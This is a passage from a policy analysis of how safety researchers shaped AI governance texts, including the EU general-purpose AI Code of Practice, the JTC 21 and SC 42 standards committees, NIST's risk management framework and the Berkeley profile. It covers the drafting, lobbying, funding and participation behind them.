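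Torchio and Goodger list three things that the final text lost: protections for whistleblowers, the earlier risk taxonomy, and assessments of whether a company's framework is adequate. The first and third losses are smaller than they sound. In December, the chairs described their whistleblowing section as a summary of obligations under an existing EU directive, and Article 87 of the Act applies that directive to reports of infringements regardless of what the Code contains. The December text also required an adequacy assessment at least every six months, and Microsoft complained that reporting on them so often would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources" into redundant paperwork. Signatories must still review their frameworks about once a year.

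Torchio and Goodger separately discuss a more serious gap. Companies must send the AI Office a full report on a model only when they release it, so regulators may not learn about a dangerous ability until the company has been using the model internally for months. Torchio and Goodger are right about the timing of the reports, but they are too harsh in writing that the final Code has no safeguards against systemic risk during development, because signatories must still assess risks at milestones in training.

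This gap predates the last months of lobbying. In December 2024 the chairs had already made the report due by the day of release, and they presented this as a reassurance to companies.

### How much of the Code was already industry practice

If companies were already doing most of what the chairs wrote down, the drafting achieved less than the length of the text suggests. To test this, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They searched these documents, mostly safety frameworks and model cards (the descriptions that companies publish with a new model), for passages relevant to each measure in the 16 safety and security commitments. For the majority of the measures,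 they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

The result counts against the complaint that the chairs had invented a new and unworkable regime. It is weaker evidence that the Code changed nothing. Five companies are fewer than half of more than a dozen, so even a measure with good precedent may have been new to most of them, and a minority of measures had less support than that. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without committing the company to it. A company that writes that it "may consult external experts" has a passage relevant to external evaluation, but it has not promised to have any. Stelling and colleagues state that they did not assess legal compliance. They also could not count unpublished practices, so in some cases they may have understated what companies did.

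There is some circularity too, because the chairs were deliberately following industry practice, and in the second draft they listed established practice among their criteria for choosing risks. Measures with precedent were therefore more likely to get into the text, and perhaps to stay there. Campos, a co-author, had taken part in the drafting and later praised the result, so he had some interest in showing that the demands were reasonable.

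Most of the chapter seems to have turned the practices of the more careful companies into commitments for all signatories. This matters even where the wording is not new, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, and outsiders cannot demand to see whether it followed the policy. A signatory that weakens its framework has to explain itself to the AI Office. The value of the drafting therefore depends a good deal on how many companies would have abandoned their policies without it.

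### Did the companies weaken it?

Many observers think the researchers lost more than they won. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati made this case shortly before the Code came out, in the Tech Policy Press article on pressure from American firms. Torchio and Goodger partly support this account. They found "significant concessions", particularly in the last few months, and cite a report that the US government had also tried to influence the text. Participants in the working groups said the process became much less transparent from around the third draft.

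The lobbying was persistent. Microsoft's German subsidiary alone sent the economics ministry six papers on the AI Act between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the Lobbyregister. Germany was a sensible place to apply pressure because it has a seat on the AI Board, whose opinion mattered to whether the Code would count as adequate. Twelve European digital associations also objected to the third draft. Their open letter called it "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" and said that its reporting duties were too cumbersome (Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*). The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society groups in the last round of drafting (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

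The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, Adobe and others, welcomed the final text's "additional flexibility" and its closer fit with the scope of the Act (Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)).

Those who think the core held can point out that outside evaluation, frameworks with thresholds set in advance, reports to the regulator and the public summaries of them all survived. Torchio and Goodger themselves call the Code "an acceptable compromise". Oueslati has since given it some credit too. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision), whereas the Code "demands extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity measures". They still warn that the discretion left to companies,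 and industry's part in writing the standards, could dilute the constraints.

The drafts suggest that the companies' main gain was less precise requirements. Later versions dropped the numbers, replacing percentages with "adequate", and made reviews less frequent. This is a real loss, because a regulator with few staff will find it much harder to prove that testing was inadequate than that it fell short of 75%. All the main duties remained. The companies did win one important concession, on the timing of reports, but the chairs had made it within three months of starting work. It's hard to say whether the chairs thought the law allowed no more or gave way too soon, and their confidentiality declarations prevent them from explaining.

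### Who signed

The chairs' best argument for compromise was that it would persuade companies to sign, and by that standard they did well. Torchio and Goodger counted only one refusal among the largest companies.

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025)). On the same day, Microsoft's president told Reuters that his company would probably sign. Microsoft had objected in writing to the hours targets, and it signed after they were removed. This fits the view that dropping the targets was necessary to get signatures, but Microsoft had many other objections and may have signed for other reasons.

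xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is more telling about the researchers' own work. A developer not known for its love of regulation evidently found the safety commitments tolerable. That could be because they were well drafted or because they asked little of it, and the signature alone can't settle which.

### What developers did afterwards

It is much harder to tell whether anyone behaves differently because of the Code. The most obvious evidence would be the many safety frameworks that developers have now published, but most of the large developers had promised frameworks in Seoul before the chairs began drafting. Several, including Meta, published theirs in early 2025, while the Code was still in draft, and Meta then refused to sign it. Since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has also required the largest developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents.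 A framework that appears in 2026 may therefore result from the Seoul pledge, the Californian law, the Code, or all three.

One way around this is to look for things that the Code requires and the others do not. Harmful manipulation is a good candidate, because companies disagreed about whether it belonged in a safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk that it tracks in its own framework. A few months later it signed the Code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, soon after Google had signed the Code.

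The timing of Google DeepMind's new threshold is consistent with the Code having influenced it, and this is about as close as the public record comes to showing a developer change its conduct following one of the researchers' clauses. The evidence is still weak. Google DeepMind presented the threshold as building on its own existing research into manipulation, and companies rarely announce that they have changed a safety policy because a regulator expected it.

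The reports that signatories send to the AI Office would be better evidence. They should record which risks a company assessed, who tested the model from outside, and which exemption it claimed if nobody did. But Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep confidential information in them secret, and companies publish only summaries, which can omit sensitive details. Outsiders could learn something by comparing a company's summaries over time, or by counting how often companies claim that a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one.

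The Commission gained the power to impose fines and corrective orders in August 2026, so these measures cannot explain anything developers did before then. Any earlier change came from anticipation of those powers, from the Commission's informal talks with companies, or from companies' wish to look responsible. Even now, a lack of fines could mean either that companies were complying or that the AI Office had too few staff to find out whether they were.

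Companies' own preparations suggest that the Code also had a modest effect on their internal procedures. To sign, a developer has to name the people responsible for each systemic risk, set its thresholds in writing and keep records that officials might read. Companies with mature policies already had much of this in place. The others probably had to add staff and procedures, but little of that work is public.

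The next review of the Code, due by 2027, will give researchers another chance to change it. Torchio and Goodger want companies to send interim reports to the AI Office before release, and they want the whistleblower protections restored. The case for earlier reports would be stronger if the AI Office published, even in anonymized form, how often reports had reached it too late to matter.

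## What does work on European and international standards committees involve?

A researcher on a standards committee controls much less of the text than the Code's chairs did, although a standard can end up with more legal weight than the Code. JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, has about 200 experts, and many of them work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

### Getting a seat

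Researchers join JTC 21 through a national standards body, not as private individuals. CEN and CENELEC, which run JTC 21, have members in 34 countries: the 27 EU states and seven others, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. A researcher has to approach the standards body in one of these countries and join its national mirror committee, which discusses JTC 21's drafts and settles the country's position on them. The national body can then nominate the researcher to its delegation or to one of the working groups that write the drafts. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, describes this route for campaigners in *Ongoing and past projects*.

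The same membership can also give access to SC 42, the international committee. In Luxembourg, a single national committee with 28 delegates follows both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). American researchers cannot join JTC 21 through a national body of their own, because no American body belongs to CEN or CENELEC. The Code's working groups, by contrast, accepted experts from any country.

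Some national bodies charge for membership. The European Trade Union Confederation's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) complained that high entry fees keep out organisations whose contributions would improve the standards. Several Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups had written to their economy minister to ask that the national body drop its fee.

A researcher can also join ANEC's working group on digital matters, which briefs the experts ANEC sends to JTC 21. An organisation can apply to become a liaison or partner, which lets it read working documents, propose text and comment on drafts, but not vote. The national route is probably better for a safety organisation because it gives it an indirect vote. The national bodies of 34 countries cast the votes, so an individual expert has to persuade one of them first.

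ETUC has its own seat but still finds the process frustrating. In slides for a seminar that CEN and CENELEC (2026) held in January, it pointed out that it does not have 34 experts, one to lobby each national member. It described its formal right to give an opinion on a standard as "'Nice to have', but limited teeth".

### From working draft to Official Journal

Each working group has a convenor, who chairs its meetings. A project leader is responsible for one document, and an editor maintains the text and responds to comments on it.

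Most of the work consists of comments, which experts submit clause by clause and the editor proposes an answer to. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the group then debates in a meeting. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which ETUC publishes for a JTC 21 task group, gives the timetable for a draft on accuracy and robustness. The editor's revised version went out in December 2025, experts had until 27 January to object, and the group dealt with the objections on 28 and 30 January.

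A standards committee has to reach consensus, which means that no important party still has a serious objection, even if not everyone agrees. This rule protects a lone expert from being ignored, which ordinary participants in the Code's drafting could not count on. It also lets any company in the room hold up a clause it dislikes.

In a written reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said in February 2026 that seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Five of them are from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The observers explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards. Before the Commission cites a standard, it assesses it against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC.

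The checklist makes standards different from the Code. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible, so the Code's many measures that rely on terms like "adequate" and "state of the art" would have difficulty passing. Requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The Commission evidently applies this rule flexibly, since its first AI standard is about how a company organises itself. But the chairs' abandoned target for engineering hours would have been hard to reconcile with the rule, even if the companies on the committee had agreed to it.

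A draft standard then goes through a public enquiry and sometimes a formal vote before it is cited in the Official Journal. By late 2026, only one standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, had completed this process. It covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI.

The enquiry on prEN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. The draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and their weight by population, and it attracted 1,288 comments. According to ETUC's newsletter, the editor had proposed an answer to every comment by some time in February, which works out at roughly 35 or more a day. A five-day meeting in London in early March then dealt with requests for reconsideration.

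A second vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and Portail Qualité listed the standard as published in July. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Companies that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to meet Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox noted in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The process from enquiry to citation took just under a year, including a failed vote.

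SC 42 works in a similar way on a larger scale. National bodies vote on whether to start a project, then on a committee draft, then on a draft international standard. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, while JTC 21 had 18 and 35. One of SC 42's newer projects, ISO/IEC 26200, will define ways to test large language models, which is close to what many safety researchers already do.

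The two committees share some texts, and a standard on how AI systems should log events is going through both at once. But an SC 42 standard has no effect under the AI Act unless the Europeans adopt it and the Commission agrees to cite it. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard on managing AI, and ruled that it could not serve as the standard for Article 17. In its reply, the Commission cited a "foundational" difference over what "risk" means.

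### The risk management standard

The same difference explains why JTC 21 had to write its own standard on risk management. An organisation managing its own risks worries about things like lawsuits and lost contracts, whereas the AI Act deals with harm to other people. If a hospital's triage software puts patients in the wrong order, the two approaches lead to different safeguards, and a company could manage its own risks well and still leave patients poorly protected.

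The draft standard, prEN 18228, is meant to help companies apply Article 9 of the Act, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk AI but does not cover general-purpose models as such, so the standard has little to do with the systemic risks that the Code addresses.

Work on the standard began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management* from DIN, the German standards body. According to the dates in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the committee expected to reach the public enquiry by 12 February 2025 but reached it on 7 May 2026, so the stage took 25 months instead of ten.

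This had several causes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Renaud di Francesco, who chaired the task group writing the standard, died suddenly at the end of 2024. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. In April, ETUC told readers to expect delays across the programme.

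The group also had many comments to work through. By December 2025 it was finishing a review of more than 400 reconsideration requests on this one draft, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). At ten minutes per request, which is only a guess, the review would have taken nearly 70 hours of meetings. To save time, the group had already set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks, and it planned to return to them in 2026. Portail Qualité's July list includes a "Check List for AI Risks Management", which is probably the same project. The checklist will be a technical report, which contains no requirements, so the part of the work where knowledge of how AI systems fail might have mattered most will be advisory.

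The scope also changed. An older summary, still available in Slovene on iTeh's page, addresses organisations and individuals that provide, use or are affected by AI. According to that summary, the standard would pay explicit attention to vulnerable people and include methods for judging whether a set of safeguards reduces risk to an acceptable level. The May 2026 draft is for organisations that provide AI systems. Its scope no longer mentions vulnerable people, though later clauses may still protect them, and it states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

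Much committee work consists of small decisions about wording. The draft that reached the enquiry is 71 pages long in English, and definitions take up about 15 of them. Many come from the AI Act with small edits, which the drafters record one by one. They have replaced "may" with "can" in several places, because in a standard "may" gives permission and "can" only states a possibility.

The process comes from product safety. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It first lists the hazards, such as the software marking down people with gaps in their employment. It works out who could be harmed and how, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. It compares the result with criteria it has already written down, changes the software if the risk is too high, and tests it again. Finally, it judges whether the remaining risks, taken together, are acceptable, and it keeps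 monitoring the software after it goes on sale.

The company writes its own criteria. They must be "objective", and an annex deals with evidence for them, but the committee has not said how much discrimination or how many injuries would be unacceptable. The Code's chairs reached much the same position on thresholds for systemic risk. A committee of 200 working by consensus and a team of nine independent experts both left the hardest question to the developer, which suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of an agreed answer rather than the drafting method.

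Comment periods differed by country. The Swedish body, SIS (2026), accepted comments from 11 May to 1 July, and its Finnish counterpart, SFS (2026), accepted them until 9 July. Germany's consultation on the German and English text ran later, from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

In late 2026 the standard was therefore still a draft. iTeh lists its publication date as 30 March 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 four months after the vote closed. If it then takes about as long with this standard, citation would come in the summer of 2027, and companies would have a few months to adapt before the duties for high-risk systems begin in December. The standard could be delayed further because it relies on another JTC 21 standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. That standard was also unfinished, and by July 2026 the committee was planning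 to split it into three.

### The acceleration package

The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it replaced the request and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials from the committee's secretariat, circulated by the Council of the EU. By autumn 2025 the new deadline could no longer be met either.

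At their meetings from 14 to 16 October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see those drafts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote. Any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition, which the committee would start preparing at once.

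CEN and CENELEC said, correctly, that they had consulted organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But under the package, if the vote is favourable, even sound criticism submitted during the enquiry will not change the first edition. Companies will be complying with that edition, and the second could take years.

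The package also means that outside experts should get involved earlier. Previously, a researcher with limited time could wait for the enquiry, read a fairly stable text and send comments. Now the useful time to comment is while a working group or the small drafting group is still editing the text, when only members can see it. The Commission has moved that time earlier still by deciding to carry out its own assessment before the enquiry opens, which gives the drafters good reason to treat the enquiry text as final.

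A negative vote restores the old procedure, as happened with EN 18286. The draft went to enquiry two weeks after the boards' decision, the countries voted it down, and the committee had to work through all 1,288 comments. It's unclear how many countries voted no to get their comments dealt with, but this worked for any that did. If national bodies learn from this, a package meant to save time could lead to more negative votes.

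The package has had limited success in meeting its own timetable. One standard is in the Official Journal, and the risk management standard will not be ready by the end of 2026.

### Who sits in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, the main critic of the committee's membership, published a report on AI standard-setting in January 2025 and complained to the Ombudsman that July. It described the work as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wants CEN and CENELEC to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants to name their clients, and minutes and working documents to be public.

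The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members and observers in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But ETUC's newsletter notes that 146 of 195 eligible people answered and that the sample may not be representative.

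Assuming just over half of those who answered were from outside industry, the true share would be about 38% if all 49 people who did not answer were from companies, and about 63% if none were. "Independent" is also a loose category, as it could include a consultant whose main client is an AI developer. ANEC, by contrast, tells campaigners that industry sends "the vast majority" of the experts, but gives no count.

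A headcount may not be the best measure, because an expert whose employer pays for the time can attend every meeting and comment on every draft, and an unpaid one can't. ETUC wrote in its seminar slides that only "professional" standardizers can afford to take part. The Commission didn't deny that industry plays a central part, and argued that companies are the main users of the standards and have the technical knowledge to write them.

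EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in European standardisation. The grants in the table are yearly averages for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Part in JTC 21 | EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | small and medium-sized companies | convenes the working group responsible for risk and quality management | €1.65 million |
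| ANEC | consumers | has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | the environment | mostly follows the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | workers | leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

No organisation on this list represents AI safety in the sense most safety researchers use, and a new organisation that did would not be eligible for the grants. Other groups attend without such status, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. ANEC also raised money from a private fund to train nine consumer experts from eight countries for JTC 21 work.

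Outsiders cannot settle the argument about numbers because the names are secret. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, forbids participants from revealing who said what or whom they work for. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

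It also rejected the suggestion that committees should follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is correct, and the presence of these companies is the clearest difference from the Code, whose chairs could not have such conflicts. The argument is weaker against publishing members' affiliations, because that would exclude nobody.

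The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied in detail, but its answers on secrecy did not satisfy her. In a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the EU's highest court has required public access to finished harmonised standards but has not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

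The people who run the process worry instead about skills. The secretariat's slides for the Council listed the large number of experts new to drafting standards among the causes of delay. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, which drew about 200 people from 22 European countries, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible, since a committee can have plenty of newcomers and still lack people who both know how AI systems fail and can write requirements that an auditor could check. Safety researchers often know how AI systems fail but seldom know how to write such requirements, so they are likely to spend their first months learning.

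### What safety researchers have done there

SaferAI, the risk management organisation that Campos runs, has gone furthest in this work. Its head of standardisation, James Gealy, co-leads the project for the risk management standard, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits an SC 42 document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models. The risk management standard carries more legal weight, but the SC 42 document is closer to safety organisations' research and could help people who test models under the Code.

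*James Gealy*, a profile on the OECD's AI website, describes his fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on testing and launching spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. That is a sensible background for a standard built on product safety. Because he did not come from AI research, SaferAI got one of the most influential posts in JTC 21 without taking a researcher away from research, at least in his case.

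People from SaferAI attended the Copenhagen meeting as members of national delegations, which can vote. ETUC's report on the meeting lists them separately from groups that have their own seats, such as the trade unions.

The AI Standards Lab offers researchers a less demanding way to help, because its volunteers don't have to join a committee. They work online, writing up current practice in AI risk management in a form that standards bodies can use directly. Some of this writing is public. CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy leaves room for this by letting experts keep using text they contribute, provided that doing so does not harm the joint work. The Lab still needs someone inside a committee to argue for its text, because even a good paragraph is unlikely to be kept if nobody defends it in a comment meeting.

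Judging what any of these people changed is much harder than it was for the Code, whose drafts were public. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, and members may not describe each other's positions. Gealy may have preserved important clauses in the risk management standard or kept bad ones out, but an outsider can compare only the scope statements and the enquiry text.

### Time and money

No public record gives the hours that committee experts spend. CEN and CENELEC presumably have a rough idea, because the inclusiveness survey asked members about their time commitments.

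Between mid-November 2025 and mid-March 2026, JTC 21 held a four-day plenary in Copenhagen, a three-day workshop in Delft on the drafts about bias and datasets, the five-day meeting in London on quality management, and a three-day plenary online. Someone who attended them all would have spent 15 days in meetings in four months. Few people would have, since different working groups handle the drafts. But that total excludes reading, writing comments, other online sessions and the national mirror committee, which probably take an active expert more time than the big meetings do. The workshop and the London meeting were hybrid, so experts could avoid some travel.

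An editor or project leader does far more than an ordinary member. The editor who had 1,288 comments to answer could not skip a difficult week, as an ordinary member can.

Most experts rely on an employer for funding. For others, ANEC suggests national ministries, private foundations and StandICT, an EU-funded programme that gives grants to people who work on digital technology standards. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* names two German fellows, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, as convenors connected with the standard, but does not list what they received. ANEC also warns that organisations without their own AI expertise will often have to hire an expert to represent them. A safety organisation usually has the expertise already, so its main cost is the salary of someone who could be doing other work.

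## What part do researchers play in national guidance?

Researchers can contribute to national guidance with far less commitment than the Code or a standards committee required. Officials usually write the text, and anyone can send them comments without first getting a seat. A few safety researchers have also written passages or whole documents for officials to use. Companies can ignore the guidance until a law, a contract or a court refers to it.

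### The American framework

The best documented case is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress asked for it in 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Before the release, NIST published a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops that each drew hundreds of people, according to Newman's *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST spent 18 months on the framework and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

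Companies made full use of the chance to comment. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, responded at every stage and was pleased that the second draft included some of its feedback.

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, four researchers at Berkeley (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) wrote text on catastrophic risks that NIST could paste into its framework. NIST had shown some openness to the subject but wanted practical guidance, and the researchers assumed that its staff lacked the resources to write it in depth.

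The researchers designed the text to be easy to adopt. Each piece had to be small, compatible with existing standards and usable for about ten years, and NIST had to be able to accept one piece and reject another. To rate the harm an AI system might do, they adapted a table NIST already used for information security, widening "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and adding factors that could lead to catastrophe. In another passage, they told companies which staff should list the ways people might misuse a system, and told them to revisit the list at least once a year.

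It's hard to tell how much of this NIST used. The final framework has one strong sentence on the subject, which advises companies to safely stop development and deployment if a system poses catastrophic risks, and not to resume until they can manage those risks well enough. But NIST had already raised catastrophic risks in its December 2021 concept paper, six months before the Berkeley paper came out. The Berkeley researchers had sent NIST earlier submissions, so they, along with many others, may have had some influence on the concept paper too.

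Most of the detail probably did not get into the framework. When Barrett and colleagues revised their paper in February 2023, a month after the framework's release, they still wrote that NIST treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a matter for detailed guidance. They also added a note for readers sent to the paper as an "informative reference", so they seem to have expected NIST's online companion to the framework to cite it.

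### The Berkeley profile

The 2022 paper also recommended that NIST write a "profile" for general-purpose AI, a supplement that applies the framework to one kind of technology. Barrett's team then wrote one. The first version came out in 2023. The second, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), has eight authors. The team gathered comments through online workshops, interviews and public drafts.

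The profile goes through the framework's short statements of good practice and explains what each means for a company that builds large models. One of NIST's statements is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", which a company could satisfy even if the tolerances it documented were very high. The profile adds that the company should set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks and check them when deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development. It also calls for red-teaming, and for staged release before a developer makes a model's weights available to download.

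Much of this resembles what the Code's chairs later required, and the Berkeley team likewise drew on what leading companies were already doing. The team left out some subjects because nobody yet had practices good enough to recommend. In the 2025 version, the omitted subjects included AI agents and methods for interpreting the inner workings of large models. A profile for agents followed in February 2026. It is 67 pages long, and five of its six authors had worked on the earlier profile, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

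No one has published a count of the hours researchers spend on this work, but the funding gives a rough idea. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended six grants for standards work to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and to the university centre that publishes the profile. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) describes the largest grant.

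| Year | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| 2022 | $210,000 | $20,000 |
| 2024 | $713,000 | $200,000 |

The grants total $1,468,000. Assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, that pays for a little over seven years of one person's work, which is close to the most time the nine safety chairs could have spent on the Code. This estimate could be too high, because the grants covered standards work in general and not only the profile, or too low, because other funders may have contributed.

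The profile has no legal force. The people who drafted it call it "soft law", meaning norms that companies have reasons to follow and regulators may later borrow from. Their Tech Policy Press piece, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, calls for such standards to become mandatory and for regulators to have the powers and money to enforce them.

### NIST after the change of government

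NIST eventually published its own profile, on generative AI, on 26 July 2024, partly to carry out an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). It had posted a draft on 29 April. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, commented on 2 June, as did Amazon and the American Bankers Association, according to NIST. Writing such a comment probably takes a few days, though a careful one could take a couple of weeks.

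In 2024 NIST also issued a draft on how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse their most capable models. The Berkeley team worked both documents into the 2025 version of their profile, so by then NIST and researchers were drawing on each other's work.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order. That June the government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. In July the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The revision was still in progress in 2026, according to the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), which the agency keeps up to date. The White House did not list catastrophic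 risk for removal, but the revision gives critics of the sentence about ceasing development a chance to object to it.

In 2026 CAISI mainly needs help with measurement. The tasks NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee include developing the science of evaluating AI models, keeping national security evaluations up to date, and checking Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Early in the year, CAISI requested information on securing AI agents and comments on a draft about automated benchmark tests for language models. In February it started an initiative on standards for agents, according to AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an unsigned guide. A researcher who already tests agents could answer most of these requests from existing work, while the Berkeley team could rely on existing work much less in its drafting on catastrophic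 risk.

### Britain and China

In Britain, the researchers who write about testing methods are often government employees. The AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates advanced models and publishes some of its methods, including Inspect, free software for running evaluations. These publications grow out of research the staff were already doing, so they take little time away from it. They have no legal force, and the institute has warned that its evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function" (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

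The British government consulted on a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in 2024, and researchers could comment, as they could at NIST. The government published the code in January 2025 as a voluntary text, then took it to ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, which published a technical specification based on it a few months later. The requirements thus reached companies well beyond Britain without a new law, but following them gives a company no presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act.

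China has tied technical texts to official approval more directly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a Chinese draft standard on "specific tests a generative AI model must pass before registering". The paper reports that China began its AI standards work through the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, but does not mention any role for independent safety researchers.

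### How optional guidance gains force

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight through the courts. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly freezes thousands of accounts and the customers sue for negligence. Their lawyers can ask why the bank skipped checks that the government had recommended, and the bank will find that awkward to answer even though it broke no rule. Barrett and colleagues predicted that courts and insurers would treat NIST's AI framework this way, because companies can already use its cybersecurity framework as evidence that they took due care.

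Government purchasing could have a quicker effect. Federal agencies must follow White House budget office guidance when they use AI, and Schlenoff, a NIST official, said in a 2026 keynote that NIST planned to help them use the framework to do so. NIST is also adding AI-specific material to the security controls that agencies already apply, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*. If an agency writes any of this into a contract, the supplier must comply to make the sale.

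State law offers the clearest example. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, refers to NIST's generative AI profile by name. A company accused of breaking the law has a defence if it found the problem through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework. AI Era lists Texas, Colorado and Virginia as states whose laws give some protection to companies that follow the NIST framework. The list is not fully reliable, because Virginia's governor vetoed that state's main AI bill in March 2025.

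So a profile that Apollo Research and others commented on in June 2024 can now affect the outcome of a case in Texas, although the executive order behind it is no longer in force. The effect is limited because the law mostly prohibits a few intentional abuses, which a developer of general-purpose models would seldom be accused of. Because the law refers to the latest version of the profile, federal officials can also change what the Texas defence requires by editing it. The federal government may restrict this route further, since an executive order of December 2025 targeted state laws that obstruct its AI policy.

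### Should government institutes do the drafting?

It seems wasteful for researchers to write standards in their own time if officials are paid to do it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* makes a related case, based not on pay but on the institutes' technical staff, government standing, and ability to bring companies and researchers together. It suggests that institutes in allied countries could write standards themselves, such as safety thresholds for the most capable models. They could also negotiate with China on matters like incident response, or advise their countries' delegations to SC 42.

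The American experience gives the idea some support. NIST's staff wrote the guidance and sorted the comments, so Apollo Research could submit its views and return to its research, while the Code's chairs worked for ten months without pay.

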